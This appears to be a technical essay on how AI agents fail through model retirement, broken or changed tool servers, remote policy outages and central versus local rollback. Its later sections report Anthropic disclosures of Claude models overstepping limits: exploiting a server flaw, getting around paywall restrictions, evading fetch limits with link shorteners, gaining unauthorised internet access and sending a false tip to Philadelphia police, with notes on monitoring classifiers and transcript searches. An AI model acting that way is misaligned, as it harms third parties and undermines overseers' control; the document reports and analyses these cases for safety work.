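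An agent's operator can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of tasks with known answers every day. The operator needs about 44 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Anthropic at first misdirected 0.8% of requests, so a run of 44 tasks would have had only a 30% chance of including even one of them. Daily tests therefore catch changes that affect many requests much better than changes that affect few, and the agent still needs to check each piece of work when it finishes.

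A model can also differ between hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found in 2026 that each combination of model and provider should be judged separately, because delays depend on both. An operator that switches hosts because of an outage should rerun the fixed tasks, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

When a provider retires a model on a scheduled date, every request for it fails from that day on, as *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, Google shut down its Gemini 2.0 Flash family on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI scheduled six older models to shut down on 23 October 2026. According to trackers cited in the study, a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

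If an agent's settings name a specific model, that model's retirement affects the agent much like an expired certificate, except that the operator can't renew the model and its replacement will behave differently. The operator should run the old and new models side by side on the fixed tasks before the shutdown date. If there is time, a long migration should finish with the model that started it. The program should record the exact model version beside each file so that, if the provider later admits a fault in that version, the operator can find the affected files without inspecting everything the agent has touched.

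## When tool servers or remote policies fail

A local AI agent with a working model can still fail because of the tool servers it calls or the remote policy that limits its actions. When a tool server breaks, the agents that use it have problems at about the same time. A policy failure is harder to notice because the agent may keep working under old rules or none.

### From a tool list to a result

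Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the overdue tasks in Asana, a service for tracking work, and save them in a file. The agent's program has the address of Asana's tool server in its settings and requests a list of the server's tools. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The program gives this list to the model, which outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a due date. The program sends that call to the server and returns the result to the model, which then outputs an instruction for the program to write the file.

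The program can reuse its copy of the server's tool list for as long as the server allows, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The server can also notify programs when the list changes, but only those that have subscribed. Other programs may keep calling a tool that no longer exists until their copies expire.

The specification distinguishes two kinds of error. A *protocol error* means something is wrong with the request or the server, such as an unknown tool. A *tool execution error* means the tool received the call but couldn't do the job, perhaps because a date was in the wrong format. The program should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct its call. It may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to recover from them.

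### A tool that has disappeared

Many public tool servers don't last long. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,869 remote servers from the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random entries from the official MCP registry, of which 40 were unreachable on 24 October 2026 and 119 a month later. One host accounted for 47 of the November failures, and without its entries the number rose only from 40 to 72. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scan of internet-facing servers in which 193 of 464 were unreachable about three days later, apparently because many were temporary.

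These figures are a good reason not to build a business process on a randomly chosen tool server. They are weak evidence about popular servers, because an abandoned experiment counts as much as Asana's server, and a single failed check could mean either a closed server or a brief outage. For widely used servers, the best evidence is their operators' incident reports.

GitHub (2025) reported that its MCP server wrongly returned "not found" errors for 67 minutes on 29 September 2025. The errors affected 0.2% of requests on average and about 2% at the peak, and stopped when engineers reversed an upgrade. Retrying would nearly always have worked, unless the agent had deleted the server from its settings after the first error and so needed local repair.

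A stored list can also prolong a failure. On 26 May 2026, a faulty change shortened the list of AI models available in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub reversed the change within 24 minutes, but some users were still missing models an hour later because their stored lists had not expired (GitHub, 2026). A stored list of tools could prolong a failure in the same way if it takes a long time to expire.

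Sometimes the server is running but the agent's program can't communicate with it. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 removed the exchange of messages that opened a connection in earlier versions. In November, Wang and colleagues could identify the version in use at 549 of their 1,000 addresses, and 400 of those responded only to the old exchange. A program that supports only the new version can't connect to those 400 servers. The researchers recommend that programs keep the old method as a fallback.

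Planned closures can require local work too. When Asana shut down its first MCP address, Dust, which runs agents for businesses, moved its customers' settings to the new one. But each workspace that used Asana still had to set up its connection again before its agents could reach the data, according to Dust's *Asana MCP update*.

### Errors and calls that never finish

The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 also affected AI agents. Asana's MCP server relied on a Cloudflare storage service, and Asana (2025) estimated that about 100 users got errors or couldn't connect over three hours. An agent's owner would find this dependency only by asking who runs the services behind each tool server.

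Lost sign-ins take longer to repair. On 8 December 2025, ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to outside services, began to disconnect. OpenAI fixed the cause and restored the vast majority centrally, but a small fraction of users had to reconnect by hand. One user described a similar problem with Asana's server in 2025 in a forum post, *MCP server keeps trying to re-auth while I'm away*. The server requested a new sign-in overnight, the request timed out, and every later call hung until the user deleted the saved sign-in files.

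A tool server can appear connected when it isn't working. Elkins (2025), in *Is the Atlassian MCP down?*, described a day when Claude Code showed Atlassian's server as connected and signed in, but calls hung, once for nearly 40 minutes. Reconnecting didn't help at first but worked the next day. Individual reports like this can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that an agent needs a time limit on each call and that a small real request, such as looking up the user's own name, is a better test than a "connected" label.

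### Wrong data from a working server

Asana's most serious MCP failure produced no error messages. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana discovered on 4 June 2025 that a bug in its MCP server could expose one organisation's tasks, comments, uploaded files and other data to users in another. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug had been there for about a month.

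Asana took the server offline the next day and kept it off for 12 days. In its public status notices, Asana called the outage "maintenance" until 16 June, when it first mentioned a bug, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). It contacted the affected organisations separately. Closing the server stopped the leak but couldn't remove anything that agents had already copied into files or reports.

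An agent would have had trouble detecting this fault, since another company's tasks have the same format as those of the agent's own company. A tool can publish an *output schema*, which defines the structure of its results, and the specification recommends that programs check results against it. This check catches a missing field but not a wrong value, just as a format check can miss a harmful settings file. The agent's program could also reject any project number in the results that isn't on a list of the company's own projects.

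Developers report many less dramatic faults. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) analysed 833 confirmed fault reports found by searching 473 server projects. They note that a server can keep running while giving incorrect service, for example by accepting a setting and then ignoring it. The 55 developers they surveyed had met an average of 20 of the 27 kinds of fault. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of 407 faults in 279 projects, found that configuration problems were the most common. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) gives the example of a server that garbles its replies by writing log messages into the same channel. None of these studies counted successful calls, so they can't give a failure rate.

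### A tool that has changed

Tools change often even when their servers stay up. Liu and colleagues traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

They then tested 12 models on 201 tasks, before and after changes to the tools. In one task, a tool that searches for train tickets gained an option for a minimum price, and its description gained advice on finding station codes. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered scores, while removing redundant ones had little effect. A model wrote the changes, following patterns from real updates, because many old versions of real tools no longer ran. The study shows that ordinary-looking changes can disrupt an agent, but the drop may be larger or smaller with real updates or newer models.

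The model reads a tool's description when choosing what to do. If a developer changes "lists overdue tasks" to "lists and closes overdue tasks", an agent may start closing tasks although nothing on the user's machine has changed. The program should save a fingerprint of each tool entry the owner approves, and hold the tool for review if the entry changes. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked registry descriptions for 89 days, recommends tying approval to the exact text and regularly rechecking every server. Rechecking mainly the servers that had changed before would miss too many changes on the others.

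A fingerprint can't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its description stays the same. Regular test calls can, but they also raise false alarms. *ProbeID* (2026) reports a test of 18 real servers in which 4 of 59 tools behaved differently after 24 hours. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. Test calls work best on stable facts, such as the contents of a sample project that nobody edits.

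### Stop, report or use an alternative

| Failure | What the program sees | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | No connection, or "unknown tool" | Refresh the tool list and retry briefly, then use an approved alternative or report |
| Errors | An error, or no reply within the time limit | Retry a search after a delay; check the outcome of a change before repeating it |
| Wrong data | A normal reply that fails a check | Stop using the tool, hold any action based on its data, and report |
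| Changed tool | A new fingerprint or a failed test call | Stop using the tool until its owner approves the change |

The owner should choose the alternative in advance, because a model that picks a substitute from a public registry may send company data to an unknown operator. Some agents can enforce the choice. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that administrators of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can list approved tool servers, and Codex then enables a server only if its name and its address or command match an entry. For the overdue tasks, a suitable alternative might be last night's export from Asana, as long as the agent puts the export's date in the file.

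The agent also has to report failed calls. If it can't reach Asana and writes an empty list, the manager will conclude that nothing is overdue. The program can prevent this by marking the job as incomplete whenever a required call fails, whatever the model writes.

### Remote policy in Claude Code

A company may want to keep its programmers' agents away from password files or limit them to certain tool servers. An owner of the company's Claude Code account can set such rules in Anthropic's administration console. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, Claude Code on each machine fetches the rules at startup, saves a local copy and checks for changes every hour while a session is open.

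On later launches, the saved rules apply at once while the program fetches the current ones in the background. If that fetch fails, the saved rules stay in force. A machine that has never fetched any rules continues without them. In an interactive session, the user gets a warning in either case. Rules the company has installed on the machine itself still apply.

Even on a successful first launch, a session can run briefly without the remote rules. When a developer signs in at startup, the program waits up to five seconds for the rules. If they haven't arrived by then, it opens the session anyway and applies them when they do.

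An optional setting, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, makes the program wait for fresh rules at startup and exit if it can't get them. The program saves this setting with the other rules, so it also applies at later launches. To cover the first launch, the company has to install the setting on the machine. The sign-in commands still work, because an expired sign-in may have caused the failure. If a company delivers rules through its own Claude gateway, the program exits at startup when it can't get them, even without this setting.

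The exit prevents a session from starting without current rules, but it applies only at startup. If an hourly check fails, a running session continues with the rules it has, which may be out of date.

Claude Code also keeps a copy of the last policy it accepted. If part of a new policy is invalid, it reports an error, drops the invalid entries and applies the rest. If none of the new policy is usable, it keeps using the old one. With the optional setting on, it exits instead, so one badly broken policy could stop a whole company from starting the agent. The owner could fix this centrally, because the agent fetches the policy again at each launch. Server-managed rules apply to everyone in the organisation, so to try a new policy on a few people first, the owner has to deliver it another way. Anthropic recommends checking the change on a test machine.

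### How long a new rule takes

If sessions check hourly for new rules, at evenly spread times, a new rule reaches a connected session after 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. With 1,000 sessions open, about 250 have the rule after 15 minutes. The 1,000 sessions run for a combined total of about 500 hours under the old rules.

A failed check lengthens the delay. Suppose the owner saves a rule just as a 47-minute outage of the settings service begins, and a session whose check fails waits an hour before checking again. About 783 of the 1,000 sessions have a check fail during the outage. The average delay rises from 30 minutes to 77 minutes, and the longest from 60 minutes to 107 minutes.

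Companies that control their computers' settings with device-management software can shorten the wait. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code checks for rules delivered this way every 30 minutes, so the average delay is 15 minutes once they reach the machine. Claude Code reloads a policy file as soon as the file changes. The software that delivers the rules or the file may add its own delay.

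A new default model, a new minimum version of the program and the exit-on-failure setting take effect only at the next launch, regardless of how they are delivered. Certain server-managed changes, such as a new command for the program to run after each edit, take effect in an interactive session only after the user accepts them. Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind. Raising the minimum version prevents an old copy from starting but doesn't end a session that is already running.

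An hour's delay is acceptable for most rules but not in an emergency. If an agent must stop changing a customer database immediately, the company should withdraw the agent's access at the database. If the database checks permission on every request, it will reject the agent's next one, whatever rules the local program has.

### When saved rules expire

OpenAI's Codex handled remote policy somewhat differently. As documented in June 2026, Codex first looked for an unexpired saved copy of the policy. If it had none, it tried several times to fetch the policy, and if that failed, it continued without it. OpenAI called this "best-effort".

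Claude Code keeps using its old rules however long an outage lasts. Codex, as documented, would use its saved rules until they expired and then start new sessions without them. If the saved copy lasted 30 minutes and the outage two hours, sessions started in the last 90 minutes could have no cloud rules. Expiry could therefore remove restrictions, whereas it normally limits how long a program can rely on outdated permissions.

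For both products, a company can reduce this risk by installing a strict minimum policy on each machine. Codex combines that policy with the cloud rules. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranking source that has any rules, with a few exceptions, so the installed policy generally applies only when no server rules are available. The server policy therefore has to repeat the minimum rules unless the company turns on an option that combines the sources.

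### Should an agent fail open or closed?

The case for failing open is that work continues. Rules rarely change from one day to the next, and most changes aren't urgent. If an agent needs a fresh policy for every session, a fault in the settings service can stop thousands of people from working even though their model and files are fine. Some of them may be repairing another outage.

The argument for failing closed is that an agent can act faster than anyone can supervise it. A company may have changed a rule because something had gone wrong, and a machine without saved rules may allow everything the company meant to forbid. Stopping the agent may also interrupt less work than it seems. Claude Code fetches server-managed rules from the same address that provides Anthropic's models, so when that address is unreachable the agent can't do much anyway. Failing closed interrupts more work only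 when the settings service fails and the model doesn't.

The office door calculation also applies here, but the result depends on whether the agent has old rules or none. Suppose that refusing to start a session costs £50 of work. With day-old rules, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the rules have since changed and the session would break the new ones. Continuing is then cheaper unless the harm would exceed £500,000. With no rules, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the session does something the policy forbids. Continuing is then cheaper only if the harm would be less than £5,000. An agent that could do £20,000 of damage should therefore continue with yesterday's rules but stop if it has none, which requires a setting that distinguishes the two cases.

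PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a similar choice for Claude Code's *sandbox*, a barrier that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. If a user has turned the sandbox on but it can't start, Claude Code by default gives a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can make the program exit instead, which is better where the sandbox protects anything valuable.

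### A rule based on possible harm

One decision for the whole agent is too crude, because the same session may read a file and then delete a database. A designer can instead decide by the worst harm each action could plausibly do:

| Action | Saved rules under a day old | Older saved rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary project files | Continue | Continue | Continue within built-in limits |
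| Edit files in a separate copy | Continue | Read only | Read only |
| Send messages, pay, delete or publish | Wait for current rules | Wait for current rules | Wait for current rules |

The one-day limit is an example. A hospital might choose an hour, and someone working alone on a hobby project might choose a month. The rule in the last row will delay some urgent work, so a named person should be able to approve a single action after seeing exactly what it will do. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar split in the company's own use of Codex, where routine work continues and higher-risk actions stop for review.

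Read-only operation needs limits too, because a local agent sends much of what it reads to a hosted model. The built-in rules should block it from reading passwords and customer records. The agent should also stop calling outside tool servers, since even a search request can contain confidential text. It could still explain code, diagnose faults or list edits for later. Codex already has a read-only sandbox mode that a designer could use for this.

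A tool server may label its tools as harmless, but MCP's specification requires programs to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. The company should therefore make its own list of read-only tools. It can test this setup by blocking the settings service and starting the agent on two machines, one with saved rules and one that has never fetched any.

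## Estimating what a central repair can and cannot undo

Withdrawing an agent's access to a database prevents further changes but doesn't reverse the ones it has already made. Withdrawing a faulty model update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, has the same limitation. A provider can often restore an earlier version within hours, but that doesn't recall the emails agents sent or recover the records they deleted while using the faulty one.

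### Two repair times

It helps to measure *stopping time* and *clean-up time* separately. Both start at the first harmful action. Stopping time ends when the harmful actions stop, and clean-up time ends when someone has repaired the existing harm as far as possible.

Suppose a provider releases a faulty hosted model at 9:00, and at 9:30 an accountant's agent pays an invoice twice. The provider restores the old model at 11:00. The accountant notices the second payment at the end of the month, and the supplier returns the money a week later. Restoring the old model at 10:00 would have prevented some other duplicate payments, but the accountant would have waited just as long for this refund.

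Hosting a model shortens the time needed to stop its mistakes, because the provider has to replace it in only one place. But the mistakes already made have to be cleaned up in other organisations' systems, such as the supplier's bank, which the provider usually can't change. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that those systems include *rollbacks*, which are ways to undo what an agent has done. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. But a shop may resist rollbacks if they make its sales too hard to predict, and nobody can undo an injury caused by a robot. The paper also warns that developers and users may supervise agents less carefully if someone else pays to undo the mistakes.

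### A faulty model in 100,000 agents

Suppose one faulty hosted model drives 100,000 agents, and each agent takes a harmful action once every 100 hours on average. Together they take 100,000 ÷ 100 = 1,000 harmful actions an hour. If the provider rolls the model back after two hours, the harmful actions stop, but the 2,000 already taken still have to be cleaned up.

Now suppose each agent has its own copy of the faulty model. The vendor releases a patch after the same two hours, and half the remaining faulty copies receive it every seven days (168 hours). After *t* hours, 100,000 × 2^(−t/168) copies are still faulty. Adding up their harmful actions from the release onwards gives

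1,000 × 168 / ln 2 ≈ 1,000 × 242 = 242,000

because a copy stays faulty for 242 hours, or about ten days, on average. Half of these actions happen in the first week. Four weeks after the release, 6,250 agents still have the fault and take about 1,500 harmful actions a day between them.

If only 5% of the agents had their own copies and the rest used the hosted model, the local copies would add 0.05 × 242,000 ≈ 12,100 actions after the rollback, about six times the 2,000 that all the agents took before it. Counting both periods, 5% of the agents would cause about 87% of the harm. If the provider announced a successful rollback after two hours, most of the harm would not yet have happened.

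Most owners would have nothing to repair, though they might not know it. Each hosted agent takes an average of 0.02 harmful actions in two hours, so about 98% of the agents take none. If nobody knows which agents did harm, all 100,000 owners have to check, which takes 16,667 hours at ten minutes each. Repairing the 2,000 harmful actions takes only 1,000 hours at half an hour each.

If the provider has kept records and can narrow the search to 5,000 agents, the checking takes 833 hours. Hosting can therefore shorten the clean-up because the provider has these records, even though replacing the model doesn't shorten it. The drawback is that the provider has to store its customers' instructions and files long enough to search them.

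### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on how quickly local copies get the patch and how soon anyone notices the fault:

| Where the model runs | Fault noticed after | Harmful actions before the fix | Harmful actions after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hosted | 2 hours | 2,000 | 0 |
| All local, half patched each week | 2 hours | 2,000 | 242,000 |
| 5% local, half of those patched each week | 2 hours | 2,000 | 12,100 |
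| All local, half patched each day | 2 hours | 2,000 | 34,600 |
| All local, checking for repairs every 6 hours | 2 hours | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All local, half patched each week, but 1% never | 2 hours | 2,000 | 328,000 in the first year |
| All hosted | 72 days | 1,728,000 | 0 |
| All local, half patched each week | 72 days | 1,728,000 | 242,000 |

The seven-day figure is an assumption. Firefox checked for repairs every six hours in 2019, and local agents that did the same would wait three hours on average and add only 3,000 actions. An instruction to stop using the old model takes a few bytes, even if its replacement may be a download of many gigabytes. Much of the advantage of hosting therefore comes from fast repair, which a local program can also have, though it then depends on its vendor's update server.

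A few abandoned copies can matter more than how quickly copies are patched on average. If 1% of the copies never receive the patch, those 1,000 agents together take 10 harmful actions an hour, or 87,600 in a year. People do leave software unpatched for that long. Thousands still have the smart-home app from 2020 installed.

The 72 days in the last two rows are how long Anthropic took to find a false report that one of its models had sent to the police. In total, local copies do 122 times as much harm as a hosted model if the vendor notices the problem in two hours, but only 14% more if it takes 72 days, so being able to replace a hosted model instantly helps little when detection is slow.

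### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts every harmful action equally, although one agent may misname a file and another may delete a customer database. It also assumes a constant rate of harm, whereas an attacker might trigger every agent in the same minute. Owners who notice trouble might switch their agents off before a patch arrives, which would reduce the later harm.

New harm can also occur after the rollback. The faulty model may have scheduled a payment for Friday or written a script that deletes the wrong files every night, and both will still run after the provider replaces the model. Similarly, Bambu Lab's delayed commands started printers after its cloud had recovered. If the provider stops the agents through a remote policy that they check hourly, instead of withdrawing the model, the average delay of 30 minutes allows another 500 actions.

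Existing harm can also grow before it is repaired. A wrong address in a customer record may reach the invoicing system and then a delivery company, so a correction that would have taken one edit on the first day takes three a month later. The rollback may also bring back faults that the new model was meant to fix.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives a real example of an effect that lasted after the action was over. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US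 federal, state and local agencies.

One form was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved homicides. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model sent a message claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

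Anthropic found the message in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic notified the police on 7 October by most accounts, or on 8 October by its own. The police had not known about the message until then. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

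The harmful action was over as soon as the model submitted the form, but the record was still there about 81 days later. Even if Anthropic had withdrawn Haiku 4.5 worldwide the next morning, the record would have remained. The harm was small, apparently because a spam filter caught the message. One case can't establish how often such things happen, but it shows that detection and notification can take up most of the clean-up time. After Anthropic found the message, more than a week passed before the police knew. Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

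The police couldn't have traced an anonymous message back to Anthropic on their own. Chan and colleagues propose *agent IDs*, which would identify a particular running agent and could link it to a responsible person or company. An ID on the form would have given the police someone to contact, although a message in a spam folder might still have gone unread.

Anthropic responded mostly with central changes. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline, stopped others, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models. When Anthropic tried new tools on the cases in the report, they blocked every one.

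That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic tested the tools on behaviour it already knew about. The company acknowledged that training alone isn't yet sufficient. The internet ban applies to its own evaluations, so it wouldn't stop a customer's agent from filling in a similar form. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal real-world impact, but it is hard to say what would fully repair some of the other actions. For example, a website's owner can fix the flaw that let a model get data without paying, but can't make the model's user forget the data.

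### Central control as protection

The safety case for hosted models is that their providers can see what the models do and intervene. Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on someone's own machine. They suggest that the people and agents who deal with that agent could report incidents instead. Attackers could flood such a system with false reports, and an AI model has already sent one invented sighting to a police tip line.

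A provider that holds data centrally can search it for past incidents, as Anthropic did. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found this set in August while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR.

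Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Nobody could search 100,000 privately held copies this way without their owners' help.

The search also shows that a provider can overlook evidence it already has. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the false police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results of the wider search. Anthropic considers the tip far less severe than the four incidents, so its discovery does not contradict those results, but a search for break-ins may easily miss the use of an ordinary web form. These were also Anthropic's own tests, and a provider may have less access to its customers' conversations.

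Providers can do more by blocking an action before it happens, the only central measure that leaves nothing to clean up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a *classifier*, a program that sorts actions into types. It looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If a similar check blocked 90% of the harmful actions in the invented case, 200 would need repair instead of 2,000. This classifier might have missed the police tip, since the model's assigned task was to visit web pages.

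### Central control as a risk

Central control also means that one bad decision can affect every agent. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that systems built on a shared model inherit its defects. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of employers can make worse hiring decisions overall if they all use the same algorithm, even when it doesn't malfunction and is more accurate than any one employer's alternative.

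The 100,000-agent case favors central control partly because the harm accumulates slowly. Suppose instead that a faulty new model causes each agent to take one harmful action within minutes of receiving it. If the provider switches every agent at once, 100,000 harmful actions occur before anyone reads the first complaint, and a two-hour rollback prevents none of them. If local copies download the new model at evenly spread times over a week, only about 1,190 have it after two hours (100,000 × 2/168). The vendor can then withdraw it before the rest download it, although the same slow schedule would also delay a repair.

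A hosted provider can get much of this protection by first giving a new model to 1% of agents for a day, which limits the harm to 1,000 actions. But staging only works if whoever controls the model follows the procedure. An attacker who takes over the provider's systems can skip the first stage, and an outage of the sign-in service may affect everyone, whichever model they use.

A shared failure can also lengthen the clean-up. If a support team can repair 50 actions a day, a single event with 2,000 harmful actions takes 40 days to repair, and the average customer waits about 20. If the same agents were divided among ten providers whose models failed at different times, each failure would leave 200 harmful actions, which a similar team could repair in four days. Customers would wait a tenth as long on average, even though the total number of harmful actions over the year would be the same.

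Dividing agents among providers helps less if their models fail together. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved different tests, but the same outside partner built them all, and a misconfiguration gave models that were supposed to be isolated access to the open internet. Two AI companies that hired that partner could have had the same problem. Attacks may also carry over from one model to another, and infected agents can pass on text or images that hijack other agents.

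Chan and colleagues add that shared infrastructure can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Their example is the internet's main routing protocol, which lets a network announce a route without proving that it has one. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide. Secure versions of the protocol have still spread slowly, because a network gains little from switching until many others have switched.

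Another objection is that the provider holds the evidence. The Philadelphia police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A provider that can observe every agent can also decide what outsiders find out, so central monitoring is better protection when someone else can check the records.

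### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides disagree more about quantities than about principles, and nobody seems to have measured those quantities well. Under the original assumptions, a hosted model would need to have faults 122 times as often as local copies to do as much harm overall. That figure would fall to 2.5 times if local copies checked for repairs every six hours, or to 1.14 times if a fault took 72 days to notice.

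| What to measure | Result that favours central control | Result that favours independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a harmful fault | Hours, because providers see patterns that owners miss | Months, even with central records |
| Time for local copies to get a repair | Weeks, with many never patched | Hours |
| How harm arrives | A steady trickle | A burst soon after a change |
| Overlap between different providers' faults | Different models fail together anyway | Different models fail separately |
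| How often one fault or break-in reaches every agent | Rarely, because staged releases catch it | Often enough to outweigh faster repair |

Incident reports could supply much of this information if they gave the times of the first harmful action, its discovery, the end of new harm, the notice to those affected and the last repair. Anthropic's account of the Philadelphia tip is unusual in giving several of these dates. Public disclosures alone would still be a biased sample, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed.

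A provider could get better figures from a drill. It could have 1,000 test agents create harmless false records in systems whose owners had agreed to take part, without warning the staff who monitor the agents. It could then measure how long the staff take to notice and to stop the agents, and how long the owners take to remove the last record. Repeating the drill with local copies would replace the assumed seven days with a measurement, including the time for the slowest copies.
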